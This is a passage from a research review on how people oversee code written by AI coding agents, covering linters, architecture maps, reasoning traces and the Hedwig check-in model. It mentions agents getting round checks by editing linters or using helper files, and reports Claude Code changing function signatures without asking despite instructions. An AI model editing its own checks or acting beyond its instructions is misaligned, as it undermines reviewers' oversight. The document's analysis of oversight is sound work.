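Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch, such as an "if". A function's weight is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the percentage of a program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions that each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. The large function has a weight of 160, and the four small ones have a weight of 20 each, or 80 together. The program's erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

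Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 68%, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. The share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5% of runs and averaged 44%, compared with 19% in the open-source projects. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote a separate, nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

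Comparing small test programs with established projects is a little unfair, although even the hobby projects in the sample averaged only 33% erosion. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the average for the open-source projects, but the share of stages it solved completely also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models that Orlanski and colleagues tested with such prompts, the code generally started out cleaner but still got worse at about the same rate.

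These measures concern functions and duplicated lines, and reveal little about dependencies between the parts of a system. The evidence on dependencies is more reassuring. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. They counted "architectural smells", warning signs in the dependency structure such as circular dependencies between packages.

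In the six months after adoption, the number of smells rose 1.1%, well within chance, while the amount of code grew 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines fell 6.7%, but only because there were more lines. Larsen and Moghaddam contrast this with an earlier study by He and others, which found that code complexity rose 41% in 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Agents may therefore make code messier inside each part of a system well before they damage the connections between the parts.

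Six months is a short time for an architecture to decay, and a general smell detector can't check a project's own rules. For example, a controller that queries the database would not count as one of these smells, because it creates no circular dependency. Still, the result is consistent with Ghimire and Damian, who rarely found new violations of written import rules. Automatic checks are useful mainly because a reviewer is unlikely to notice the few violations that do occur.

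### A million lines from Codex

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the application, the tests, the documentation and the team's internal tools. The first commit was in late August 2025. Five months later, the codebase had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team started with three engineers and later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it.

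These figures imply about 670 lines per pull request. Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day just to see all the code that ended up in the product. The real number would be higher because agents also rewrote and deleted code.

Early progress was slow. Lopopolo attributes this to missing tools and structure around the agent, and says the engineers' main job became supplying them. When Codex failed at a task, they asked what it lacked and had Codex build that. They also gave Codex a way to run the application, click through it in a browser and search its logs, so it could reproduce bugs and check its own fixes.

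The team also gave the code a rigid structure from the start. Each business area, such as the application's settings, has the same six layers in a fixed order. Lopopolo doesn't define the layers, but their names suggest roughly this division for the online shop:

| Layer | What it might contain in the online shop |
|---|---|
| Types | The definition of a product or an order |
| Config | Settings, such as the default currency |
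| Repo | Queries to the database |
| Service | Business logic, such as working out a refund |
| Runtime | The code that receives requests and runs the services |
| UI | The pages that customers see |

Code may depend on other layers only in one direction along this order, and only through a limited set of connections. Features that every area needs, such as login and usage logging, come in through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters reject code that breaks these rules, as do structural tests, which check how the code fits together rather than what it does. Lopopolo says that companies usually put off an architecture like this until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team using agents needs it early.

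The linters also check style and reliability, such as naming, the format of log messages and maximum file size. Another rule requires Codex to check the format of data where it enters the system, but lets the agent choose how. This helps with security as well as structure, since attackers often exploit unchecked data at trust boundaries. This rule would not have protected Moltbook, because the requests for other people's messages were correctly formatted.

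### Stopping the caching change

A rule of this kind would have stopped the agent that put a database query in the shop's catalogue controller. In OpenAI's scheme, the controller would probably belong to the Runtime layer, and only the Repo layer could import the database library. Because the controller's import of that library is not on the list of permitted connections, the linter would fail the change before anyone reviewed it.

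OpenAI's team writes its error messages as instructions to the agent. For the shop, the message might read: "Controllers may not import the database library. Add a query to the data-access layer and call it through the catalogue service." The agent can then move the query and try again. The page still ends up with a cache, and the reviewer never sees the version that broke the rule.

A rule that only restricts the direction of dependencies might let the shortcut through, because request-handling code sits above database code and is allowed to depend on it, at least indirectly. The check that Dente and colleagues used has this gap. The shop needs a list of permitted connections, or a narrower rule that only the data-access folder may import the database library.

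Even then, an agent could put the query in a general-purpose helper and call the helper from the controller. A linter that checks only the controller's own imports would pass the controller. A rule that covers every file outside the data-access folder would flag the helper.

An agent could also get past the linter by changing it. Codex wrote OpenAI's linters, and Lopopolo does not mention any special approval for changes to them. One added exception could reopen the shortcut across the whole codebase and would look trivial in a diff. A team that relies on linters instead of review should probably have a person approve every change to the rules, much as Anthropic's code owners approve changes to the core of Claude Code.

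### A short map and a separate rulebook

Codex also needs guidance to navigate the code. The team first tried putting all the guidance in one large context file, AGENTS.md. The file left less room in the context window for the task, and it held so much guidance that Codex could not distinguish the important parts from the rest. It also quickly went out of date and was hard to check automatically.

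The team cut the file to about 100 lines and used it as a table of contents for a folder containing design documents, product specifications, plans and a description of the architecture. One document lists a quality grade for each business area and layer. Linters check that the documents are up to date and link to each other correctly, and an agent regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

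Keeping a short map and enforcing rules separately is consistent with what Ghimire and Damian found in open-source projects. They checked 41,090 statements in context files about the location of a file or folder, and estimated that only 2.2% were wrong. When moving code made a statement out of date, developers or their agents fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit. The rules in these files were less reliable, and nearly all of those broken from the start stayed broken.

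Many of the broken rules described a migration that the team had not finished, such as a move away from an old library. A colleague would probably know that, but an agent that reads a rule against using the library and then finds it all over the code cannot tell which to follow. Ghimire and Damian advise teams to say which rules are goals, list the current exceptions, and enforce important rules with a linter. OpenAI's team similarly turns a document's rule into code when the document fails to produce the right behaviour.

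The map's benefit is less clear. Ghimire and Damian cite one controlled study in which context files cut agents' running time, and others that found little or no improvement in task completion. One of the latter found that agents followed explicit instructions well but did not benefit from an overview of the codebase. OpenAI's codebase may be large enough for a map to help more, but Lopopolo gives no comparison.

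### Cleaning up after the agent

The linters did not fully prevent the code from getting worse. Codex copies patterns that already exist in the code, including bad ones, so a poor solution in one place can spread. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up.

They then wrote down a set of "golden principles". On a regular schedule, Codex looks for code that departs from them, updates the quality grades and opens small pull requests to fix the code. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and they then merge automatically.

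This is a sensible way to deal with the duplication that Orlanski and colleagues measured, because it removes copies before agents can imitate them. But one of the principles is to prefer shared utility packages to separate helpers. Following it could cause the same gradual shift as the runbook that merged the shop's price-formatting code, and a one-minute review of each change would probably not reveal it.

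### What people still inspected

OpenAI's engineers chose what to build, turned users' feedback into criteria for deciding when a feature was finished, and checked the results. They could review pull requests but did not have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents to review them, and often merged them itself. It was supposed to call in a person only when a decision needed human judgement. Few checks could block a merge, because the team considered mistakes easy to fix and thought waiting would hold up too much work.

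This gives people a very good view of the architecture in one respect. If the linters work, an engineer can be sure that no page anywhere in a million lines of code queries the database directly. Nobody could promise that after reading 1,500 diffs. For anything the rules don't cover, engineers have the quality grades, which also come from Codex, and whatever they choose to read.

OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo's post is good publicity for it. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but does not explain the estimate. The post gives no figures for bugs, security holes or outages, or for how often the linters stopped a bad change. No second team used Codex without the layers, so it is unclear how much the layers helped. No one tested whether the engineers, who wrote none of the code, could explain their own system.

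Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't know how the architecture will hold up over several years, and warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment in tools. The product also started from an empty repository, so it had no old code that broke the rules. If the team whose business code imported a forbidden library in 107 places simply turned on a linter, every change would fail. That team would have to record the existing imports as exceptions, block new ones and remove the old ones gradually.

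A commentary on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, also called *Harness Engineering*, treats such tooling as an attempt to write down what experienced developers bring to their work, and argues that this attempt can only partly succeed. It recommends directing human attention to where it matters most instead of trying to remove it. OpenAI's team would probably agree, but its post gives little evidence about where human attention matters most.

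### A small test with planted faults

OpenAI's account leaves open whether strict rules make code easier to review. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, ran a small experiment on this, with an AI model as the reviewer. It used about 500 lines of Python in two versions that did the same thing. One was ordinary code. The other followed strict conventions, which included tougher linters, more exact descriptions of the data each function accepts and returns, and a separation between pure calculation and code that affects anything outside the program. The strict version also stated each module's rules in the module itself. (A module is a file of related Python code.)

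Winninger planted 11 faults in each version, and the program's tests detected none of them. Four faults were local (each within one function), three involved several files, and four broke a stated rule. The reviewer was a small version of Google's Gemma 4 that can run on a home computer.

The reviewer examined one function at a time in several passes, each with a single question. One question was whether the function did what its name and description said, and another was whether it had side effects that the description left out. If the module had rules, the reviewer checked in a further pass whether the function obeyed them. In two of the four set-ups, the reviewer also received the output of a 200-line tool that displays a module's interface, any rules written there, and the definitions of things the function uses from other files.

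| Set-up | Local (of 4) | Cross-file (of 3) | Rule-breaking (of 4) | Total (of 11) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 100% |
| Ordinary code with the tool | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 100% |
| Strict conventions | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 88.9% |
| Strict conventions with the tool | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 95.7% |

Precision, the share of the reviewer's reports that were correct, fell with strict conventions because the reviewer sometimes flagged harmless functions. Winninger suggests that a visible list of rules led it to report violations that didn't exist. The tool partly corrected this, perhaps because the reviewer could check possible violations against the definitions.

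The tool and the conventions helped the reviewer find different faults. The reviewer found one cross-file fault only when the tool showed a definition from another file. The reviewer found one rule-breaking fault only under strict conventions. The function's code was identical in both versions, but the strict version stated the rule in the same module. The reviewer missed one local fault every time, and that fault looked the same in both versions.

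### Why it helps to put a rule beside the code

Winninger's explanation is that a reviewer who reads one function at a time will apply a rule only if it comes with the function. The ordinary version had its system-wide rules in a central architecture document, and without the tool, the reviewer missed all three faults that broke them. The strict version had the same rules in the modules they governed, and the reviewer caught all three.

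The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a rule's position from the effect of the reviewer seeing it at all. One part of the paper's appendix says the reviewer of ordinary code received the central document, and another says it received only the function. The second seems more likely, because that reviewer's input averaged about 1,300 characters. In that case, the experiment mostly shows that a reviewer does better with the rule than without it. The set-up with strict conventions alone isn't a clean comparison either, because its reviewer still received the module's interface and rules as the tool would print them.

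Human reviewers have a similar problem with diffs. A reviewer may not see the shop's ban on database queries at the top of the controller file when the change is 300 lines further down. A review tool that displayed the module's rules next to the diff would help most. Winninger's tool does roughly this for an AI reviewer, but nobody has tried it with people.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

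Which setup scored best depended on how Winninger asked the questions. In an earlier trial with eight faults, the reviewer made one pass over each function. It caught five faults in ordinary code but only four with strict conventions and the tool, so the extra material seemed to hurt. Winninger found that the reviewer, a small model, tended to stop after the first problem it noticed in a function, and that longer input made this worse. Making separate passes over each function fixed the problem.

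Winninger later added three faults, the only ones that broke system-wide rules. On the original eight, separate passes caught six in ordinary code and seven with both aids. Three of the four extra faults caught in the final result therefore come from the later additions, which favour a reviewer who can see the rules. Reporting the improvement as "6 to 10 out of 11" makes the benefit look more general than it is, though the result isn't wrong, since faults of this kind are the ones of most interest here.

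The experiment was also very small, with one model reviewing one short program once in each set-up. Winninger wrote the scoring rules alongside the faults, and a report counted as correct if it named the right file and contained at least one keyword from a list. No people took part. A stronger model might find all 11 faults in ordinary code, or might benefit even more from the architectural rules. Winninger calls the results preliminary and says larger experiments may prove them wrong.

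### What a linter can't decide

Many architectural rules never become automated checks. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences in context files that stated a dependency rule, but could turn only 176 into something a program could test. Some of the rules referred to parts of the system that did not correspond to any folder. For example, a shop might have a rule that pricing must stay independent of marketing, but have code for both in the same files. A linter can't enforce that rule until someone decides which code belongs to pricing and which to marketing.

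Checkers also miss dependencies. In a sample of 40 rules that Ghimire and Damian's program reported as intact, 5 had a violation it missed. They cite a test in which ten established tools found, on average, 77% of the dependencies in sample code. Connections made only while the code is running are especially easy to miss, because no import line shows them.

A rule that blocks a change is likely to have more effect than one that only adds a line to a report. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and architects often changed the model of the architecture to match the code. In another project they cite, the check ran automatically as part of the build, and developers fixed violations before each release.

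Other questions need a decision about what the system is for. A linter can detect that the catalogue and the refund system contain similar code for formatting prices. Whether they should share that code depends on whether the two are likely to change together, which may depend on tax law or next year's plans. Someone also has to judge when a rule no longer serves its purpose, or when an exception is worth the mess it leaves. In the caching case, lower latency might have justified an exception if the shop was losing customers because of a slow page.

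The same limit applies to security. Suppose the shop gives some business customers their own prices, and the agent obeys the linter by moving its query into the data-access layer. If the cache stores one copy of the page for everyone, the next visitor may see prices that the shop negotiated with one of that visitor's competitors. The imports are the same whether or not the cache is safe, so the linter passes the code either way.

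A linter also doesn't flag dependencies that the rules allow. If the shop lets any service call any other, agents could gradually connect refunds to the catalogue, the catalogue to delivery and delivery to customer accounts, and every check would still pass. The engineers might find out only when a small change to refunds breaks the delivery page. To notice the problem earlier, they would need a picture of how the services connect and how those connections have changed.

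## A live map of the program beside the agent: the Vibe-GUIDE trial

Vibe-GUIDE, a research prototype, shows a map of a program's parts and connections next to the conversation with the coding agent and updates it as the agent changes the code. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues tested it with 16 developers (*Vibe-GUIDE*, 2026). The map made little difference to how well they understood the code overall, but it may have helped them see how the parts fit together, which is what an architectural reviewer most needs to know.

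### How the map works

When a developer opens a project, Vibe-GUIDE sends every file in it to an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which divides the program into functional modules. Each module is defined by what it does and may cover many files. The online shop might have modules for the catalogue, basket, orders, refunds, delivery and customer accounts. Each module appears as a card with a short description, and arrows with labels such as "feeds into" connect the cards. Clicking an arrow shows a one-sentence explanation of how that connection works in the code.

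Chou and colleagues took four requirements for such a map from earlier research. One is that it should be structural, following what the program does rather than how its folders are arranged. A developer who knows that a change affects refunds can judge it more easily than one who knows only which files it touched.

The map should also be live, because a fixed diagram soon stops matching the code and the developer has to work out the differences. In Vibe-GUIDE, a module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files. A module that the agent changes stays marked until the developer's next request. A tracker lists the modules and arrows that the agent has added, changed or removed.

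Developers should be able to manipulate the map, so that they can point at a part of the program instead of describing it. When they click the refunds module and type a request, Vibe-GUIDE sends both to the agent.

Finally, the map should adapt to what the developer is working on, because an overview that shows everything becomes unreadable as the program grows. Vibe-GUIDE prompts the model for no more than eight modules. Opening a module reveals its features, and a "Focus Mode" draws a more detailed map around the modules involved in the latest request.

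The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical developer who takes over an expense tracker that wrongly merges two equal payments made on the same day. She types a question about the bug into the search bar. Vibe-GUIDE identifies the module responsible and numbers a three-step reading path across the map, so she can find the relevant code without knowing any file names.

### The trial

Chou and colleagues randomly assigned eight developers to the full interface and eight to the same interface without the map. The developers had 2 to 10 years of programming experience, and nearly all used AI coding tools several times a day.

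The developers all worked on Python-Markdown, a library that turns lightly formatted text into web pages. They had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: adding numbered callout boxes, extending these into panels, and merging the panels with the table of contents. The second and third tasks each started from the code the developer's agent had produced in the previous one. Developers who finished early spent the remaining time looking through the code.

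They then answered nine questions about the program. They could still look around their interface, map included, but could not ask the agent anything.

| Measure | Graph group (median) | Chat-only group (median) | Cliff's delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 (−0.49 to +0.53) |
| Understanding of a feature they had not changed, out of 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.39 (−0.23 to +0.78) |
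| Relationships between parts, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 (−0.15 to +0.81) |
| Exact code locations, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to +0.12) |
| Slowdown on later tasks, in minutes | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

The rows on relationships and locations re-sort the points from the whole test, so they overlap with the rows above them.

Cliff's delta measures how consistently one group scores higher than the other. Pairing each of the eight graph developers with each of the eight chat-only developers gives 64 pairs. Delta is the number of pairs in which the graph developer scored higher, minus the number in which the chat-only developer did, divided by 64. A delta of +1 means that every graph developer outscored every chat-only developer, and 0 means that each group scored higher in the same number of pairs. The +0.03 for the main score is a lead of just two pairs. The +0.45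 for relationships is a lead of 29 pairs, so the graph developer scored higher in nearly three quarters of the pairs, ignoring ties.

The interval is the range of deltas reasonably compatible with the data. For relationships, it runs from a slight disadvantage for the map to a very large advantage. That range includes zero, so the trial does not establish that the map helped. Nor does it establish that the map caused the graph group's lower score on exact locations. With eight people in each group, the trial could clearly detect only a very large difference, so the near-tie on the main score does not show that the map makes no difference.

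If the pattern is real, it is a good trade-off for architectural review. Chou and colleagues point out that a developer can find a forgotten location by searching, while working out how several components fit together may require reading several files. But the graph group could look at the arrows while answering, so its score on relationships may partly reflect how well people read the graph.

The low scores in both groups are more striking than the gap between them. Each group earned 44 of 128 points on features its members had requested within the previous hour. This is a small example of cognitive debt forming quickly, and the map did not prevent it.

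Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5 scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They agreed on 354 of 368 decisions, and a fourth run settled the rest. The agreement shows that the model was consistent, but it could have been consistently too generous, for example to answers phrased in the map's vocabulary. No person marked the answers, though a human marker could have checked all 16 sets in a day or so.

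### A steadier pace

The slowdown on later tasks is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero. Every chat-only developer took longer on the later tasks than on the first, while the graph developers' times hardly changed. Chou and colleagues suggest that the map helped people carry their understanding of the project from one task to the next instead of rebuilding it. Five of the eight did consult the map before giving the agent its first instruction on at least one later task.

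Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and it was one of about twenty they made. On average, one in twenty such intervals will exclude zero by luck alone. This one is well clear of zero, so luck is not the obvious explanation, but they treat the result as exploratory and as the best candidate for a repeat study.

The times also look a little odd. The chat-only group's median on the second task was 14.5 minutes, so at least half the group passed the tests in roughly the last 30 seconds of a 15-minute task. Perhaps some people ran the final tests only when time was nearly up, in which case the figures reflect when they chose to test as well as how fast they worked.

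Everyone passed every test in both groups, so the trial says nothing about whether the map leads to better code.

### Looking at the map, typing in the chat

The developers who had the map mostly used it to look at the program. Of 241 recorded actions on the map, 205 were clicks on modules or their details. The developers sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and one person made the other four. Another developer explained that when a change affected several stages of the diagram, it was easier to paste the whole task into the chat than to decide which stage to start from. The trial therefore gives little support for steering an agent from a map.

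The Vibe-GUIDE trial gives only modest support for reviewing an agent's changes with a live map of the program. After 19 of the requests, the map showed which modules the agent had changed. Developers opened an affected module after six of these updates and used the search bar to look into one after three more. After the other ten, they did neither before sending their next request. All eight developers admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

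The tasks probably encouraged this. They came with a written brief and visible tests, and people in both groups said they had pasted the brief straight into the agent. If the tests pass and nobody will maintain the code, a developer has little reason to study the design. Chou and colleagues say they would change the tasks first in a future trial.

The map did not make people more trusting. The graph group's median trust in the agent was 17 out of 20, against 18 for the chat-only group, and nobody in the graph group would let the agent change their own project without conditions. Developers also wanted diffs and independent tests. This is reassuring, because a map that made people feel safe without getting them to check the agent's work would be worse than no map.

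### How accurate are maps drawn by a model?

The trial did not measure whether the map was accurate. Other work from 2026 suggests that models identify the parts of a program fairly well but the connections between them less reliably.

Văduva, Andreescu and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant figures in *Code2UML*. They used the same model as Vibe-GUIDE to draw seven kinds of diagram for 12 open-source projects. On average, 85.8% of the connections passed their check. The share was 99.3% for component diagrams, the closest to Vibe-GUIDE's map, and 62.1% for system context diagrams, which show the outside services a program interacts with.

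These percentages measure only how often the things at both ends of a connection existed, so they are less impressive than they sound. An arrow from refunds to delivery in a diagram of the online shop would pass as long as the shop had both, even if no code connected them. The diagrams also included only about 31% of the classes, functions and other elements in the code, and the share fell as projects grew. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since an overview has to leave things out, but the measure does not separate them from careless ones.

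In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) did try to judge whether the connections were correct. Three freely available models wrote architecture documents for 1,000 projects, working from a computed list of dependencies and files such as the README. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, then rated the documents from 1 to 5. Clarity averaged about 4, but the correctness of relationships averaged between 2.1 and 2.7. For two of the three models, larger projects tended to get slightly worse documents. Nobody had calibrated the rating model against human judges, so the gap between clarity and correctness is more informative than the individual scores. That gap is a problem for reviewers because they can easily see that a diagram is clear, but not that it is wrong.

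Flawed documents can still be useful. Sas and colleagues had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries, sometimes from only a statement of the library's purpose and sometimes with the recovered requirements and architecture as well. With the extra documents, the agent divided the code into modules more like the original's, raising the similarity score from 0.54 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, but the share of tests it passed barely changed.

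People have judged generated diagrams too, with mixed results. In *CIAO* (2026), developers found generated architecture documentation accurate overall, but errors in the diagrams were their most frequent complaint. *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) compared generated diagrams for 22 projects with the projects' own diagrams. The best method was fully accurate in 18.2% of cases and partly accurate in another 40.9%. The models in that study date from 2024, so current ones should do considerably better.

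A diagram can also be wrong and still convince the people who know the system. *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026) describes a model that drew diagrams from a company's records of planned work. Practitioners considered the diagrams highly accurate. But where the company had divided tasks by who was available, the model drew that division as a boundary in the software. Vibe-GUIDE works from code, so it would not make this particular mistake, but developers' approval would be just as weak a check on its maps.

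### When the map is wrong or too coarse

A missing arrow is the most dangerous error in the map. If an agent makes refunds depend on the catalogue and the map does not show it, a reviewer who consults the map will conclude that the two are still separate and may stop looking. Without a map, the reviewer would at least know that they had not yet settled whether the two were connected. An invented arrow does less harm, because someone who follows it into the code will find no such dependency.

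Errors in the map can also persist. After each change, Vibe-GUIDE gives the model the previous map and instructs it to return unaffected modules unchanged. This keeps the map steady enough to follow, but a wrong arrow between two modules that nobody touches may remain all session. If the developer closes and reopens the project, the model draws a new map from scratch. Chou and colleagues have not measured how much the division into modules varies between drawings. If it varies a lot, comparing maps from different sessions would mix changes in the code with changes in how the model divides it.

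A wrong map can also mislead the agent. Ghimire and Damian note that a person who finds that a folder named in a README is missing will ask someone, but an agent may act on a wrong context file without asking. In Vibe-GUIDE, a developer who clicks the wrong module because of a bad label sends the agent to the wrong part of the program.

Even an accurate map could miss the caching change in the shop's catalogue. The catalogue module has always used product data, so a map of eight modules would show the same arrow for the old route through the data-access layer and the agent's direct query. A map organised by function works well for showing that refunds have started to depend on delivery, but a linter is better for checking rules about layers, which apply across all the functions.

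The limit of eight modules also compresses a large program much more than a small one. Large projects pose a second problem because Vibe-GUIDE has to fit the whole project into one request to the model. Chou and colleagues ran it on a single project and make no claim about larger ones.

As a safeguard, a program could check the AI's arrows against the code. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an older technique, the software reflexion model, which compares a developer's own picture of a system with the structure recovered from its source code and shows where they differ. A tool could check the AI's map in the same way, flagging any arrow with no import or call behind it and any import between modules that has no arrow. Dependency checkers also miss some connections, but they would miss them for different reasons than the AI does.

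### Comparing the architecture before and after a change

Someone deciding whether to approve a change needs to know what is different, but a map of the current program does not directly show this. Rasoi, a prototype built by Sahni and colleagues, stores a map of the program after each change by the agent and highlights what the agent added, modified or removed since the previous map. The developer can start with the whole system and its outside services, then zoom in to individual components.

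Twelve people, most of them PhD students in computer science, used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android app "more robust". The agent removed a sound that warned users of problems, and the map's summary showed that something had disappeared. Another had asked an agent to split a large block of code into modules. The attempt broke the program, and the developer suspected a problem before running it because the map showed no new parts.

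A reviewer could easily have missed either problem in a long diff.

One participant used Rasoi to review a colleague's large pull request, looking at the overall shape of the change before choosing which parts to read closely. This may be the best use for such a map, because it helps people decide where to spend limited reading time and they don't have to trust it for anything more. Eight of the 12 participants said Rasoi was most useful at particular moments, such as after a refactor, rather than throughout their work. That raises some doubt about how much a map needs to be live, although developers in the Vibe-GUIDE trial often turned to the map while the agent was still working.

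Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, and only two said it made them trust the agent more. But nobody tested whether their understanding had improved, and there was no comparison group. The coding agent also draws Rasoi's maps, so if it misunderstands the architecture, the maps could contain the same mistake and the before-and-after view would then look fine.

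A tool can avoid this by computing the picture from the code. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) rearranges a pull request around its call graph, which records which functions call which. The reviewer sees a changed function followed by the changed functions it calls, instead of going through files in alphabetical order. In 15 pull requests that the researchers examined by hand, 58 of the 110 called functions that a reviewer needed to read were in a different file from their caller.

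Seven developers each reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another on GitHub. They navigated more directly with CG-Diff, and one used it as a table of contents, but their summaries of the changes were about equally good with either tool. The larger pull request involved only 28 functions.

CG-Diff would not help much with the shop's cache. It links changed functions to each other, so a call from the controller to an unchanged database library would not appear as a link. It also attaches each changed import to the function that uses it most, and some participants felt that such changes were missing from the view. It suits some pull requests better than others, since calls connected more than half of the changed functions in only about 40% of 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects.

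CodeBoarding, a tool that developers can already install, compares the architecture of two versions of a codebase by combining a computed analysis of the code with an AI model's interpretation. It can post the result on a pull request as a diagram of added, changed and deleted components. Reviewers can then see the diagram in the same place they decide whether to accept the change, which neither Vibe-GUIDE nor Rasoi offers.

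Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of such a tool on a large codebase, where reviewers need it most. The closest evidence is discouraging. Gyawali and colleagues cite ReviewVis, an earlier tool that developers found helpful for medium-sized changes but whose graph became harder to read as changes grew. A good test would include some maps with a missing arrow to see whether reviewers notice.

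A correct and detailed map of the shop would show a new arrow from the catalogue's controller to the database, but not why the agent added the connection. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their map shows where a change happened but not why, and that reviewers need both.

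## Records of what the agent did and why

The trace of an agent's reasoning and tool calls is an obvious place to look for why it added a new connection, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Process-oriented explainability

*Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes showing reviewers the agent's process alongside the diff, an approach it calls process-oriented explainability. The framework combines a set of architectural rules, a recording of the agent's work, and a graph that connects the two.

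A person writes machine-readable rules that cover design patterns, invariants and security requirements. The agent must relate its plans to these rules, and a program can check a proposed change against them before the agent commits it. For the shop's cache, this check would catch the same violation as a linter like OpenAI's, so the framework's main novelty is the recording and the graph.

A layer of software between the agent and its tools records every file operation, shell command and compiler run, along with the reasoning before it and the result. In the caching scenario, it records the agent's plan to "query the database directly from the controller for lower latency". A reviewer who reads this knows the shortcut was deliberate and can ask whether the shop needs the extra speed enough to justify an exception.

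The graph represents the recording as a chain of reasoning steps linked by actions. A "deviation detector" compares the stated intent of each step with the rules and flags any conflict. The reviewer of the cache could go straight to the flagged step, "direct DB access in controller", without reading the rest. If the agent had added the query without mentioning it, the detector would have had no stated intent to flag, but a check on the edit itself would still find the new import.

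The paper also proposes a "cognitive debt index", which would estimate how consistently reviewers engage with the graph and whether they can independently reconstruct the agent's main steps, including any that broke the rules. A low score would be a sign that reviewers no longer understood enough for their approval to mean much.

This idea is attractive because approval records can't show how much a reviewer understood, but the paper gives no formula, threshold or way of testing reviewers. A tool could easily log whether a reviewer opened the graph, but that is weak evidence of understanding. Asking reviewers to explain the steps would give better evidence but lengthen the queue. A reviewer might also reconstruct every step of one change and still not know how the shop's refund system works.

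The framework is a proposal, illustrated by one hypothetical scenario. The paper outlines how to build the software but reports no user trial or measurements, so its claim that professional reviewers would gain better oversight without extra work is a prediction.

### Deciding when the agent must stop and ask

A reviewer who reads a trace can object only to work the agent has already done. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer before acting.

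They began by surveying 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their understanding of the codebase, and 10 about security holes. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones rather than interrupt constantly, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

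In Hedwig, the program around the model enforces strict rules, such as a ban on writing to the live settings folder, regardless of the model's output. Softer preferences, such as reusing existing validation code, go into the model's prompt when they are relevant to the task.

For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Its general form, with Hedwig's 13 inputs, is

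score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

Each x is a property of the proposed action, such as how large the diff is, how much other code the action could affect, how often the developer has rejected similar actions, or how confident the model is. Each w is the weight of that property, and b is a constant. Hedwig adjusts the weights after every decision the developer makes.

In the paper's demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig lists them for inspection after the run. The agent stops only when an action scores below 0.20. If the score is roughly the chance that the developer would approve, actions scoring between 0.20 and 0.50 go ahead even though the developer would probably reject them.

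Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig learned from 20 made-up decisions by each, while Claude Code received their preferences as written instructions. Another AI model judged which operations needed a check-in.

| Developer | Agent | Check-ins | Necessary check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
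|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code changed two function signatures (the inputs a function accepts) without asking, despite instructions to ask. An unreviewed change usually does more harm than an extra interruption, so Hedwig did better for the cautious developer. But Hedwig's advantage is based on just two operations in a single run, and no real developers took part.

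Hedwig may also have learned the wrong lesson. In a separate demonstration, the cautious developer rejected changes to the program's interfaces, which should have taught Hedwig to treat risky changes more strictly. But by the paper's sign convention, the weight on risky changes moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer (+0.24) and towards a check-in for the permissive one (−0.33). This may just be an error in the write-up.

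Hedwig could also miss an architectural problem. If a developer had approved many small edits to controller files, a similar edit might score well even though it added a database query. Hedwig would also learn to ask less often from developers who approve actions without looking. It records how carefully they review, but the evaluation did not test whether this prevents the problem.

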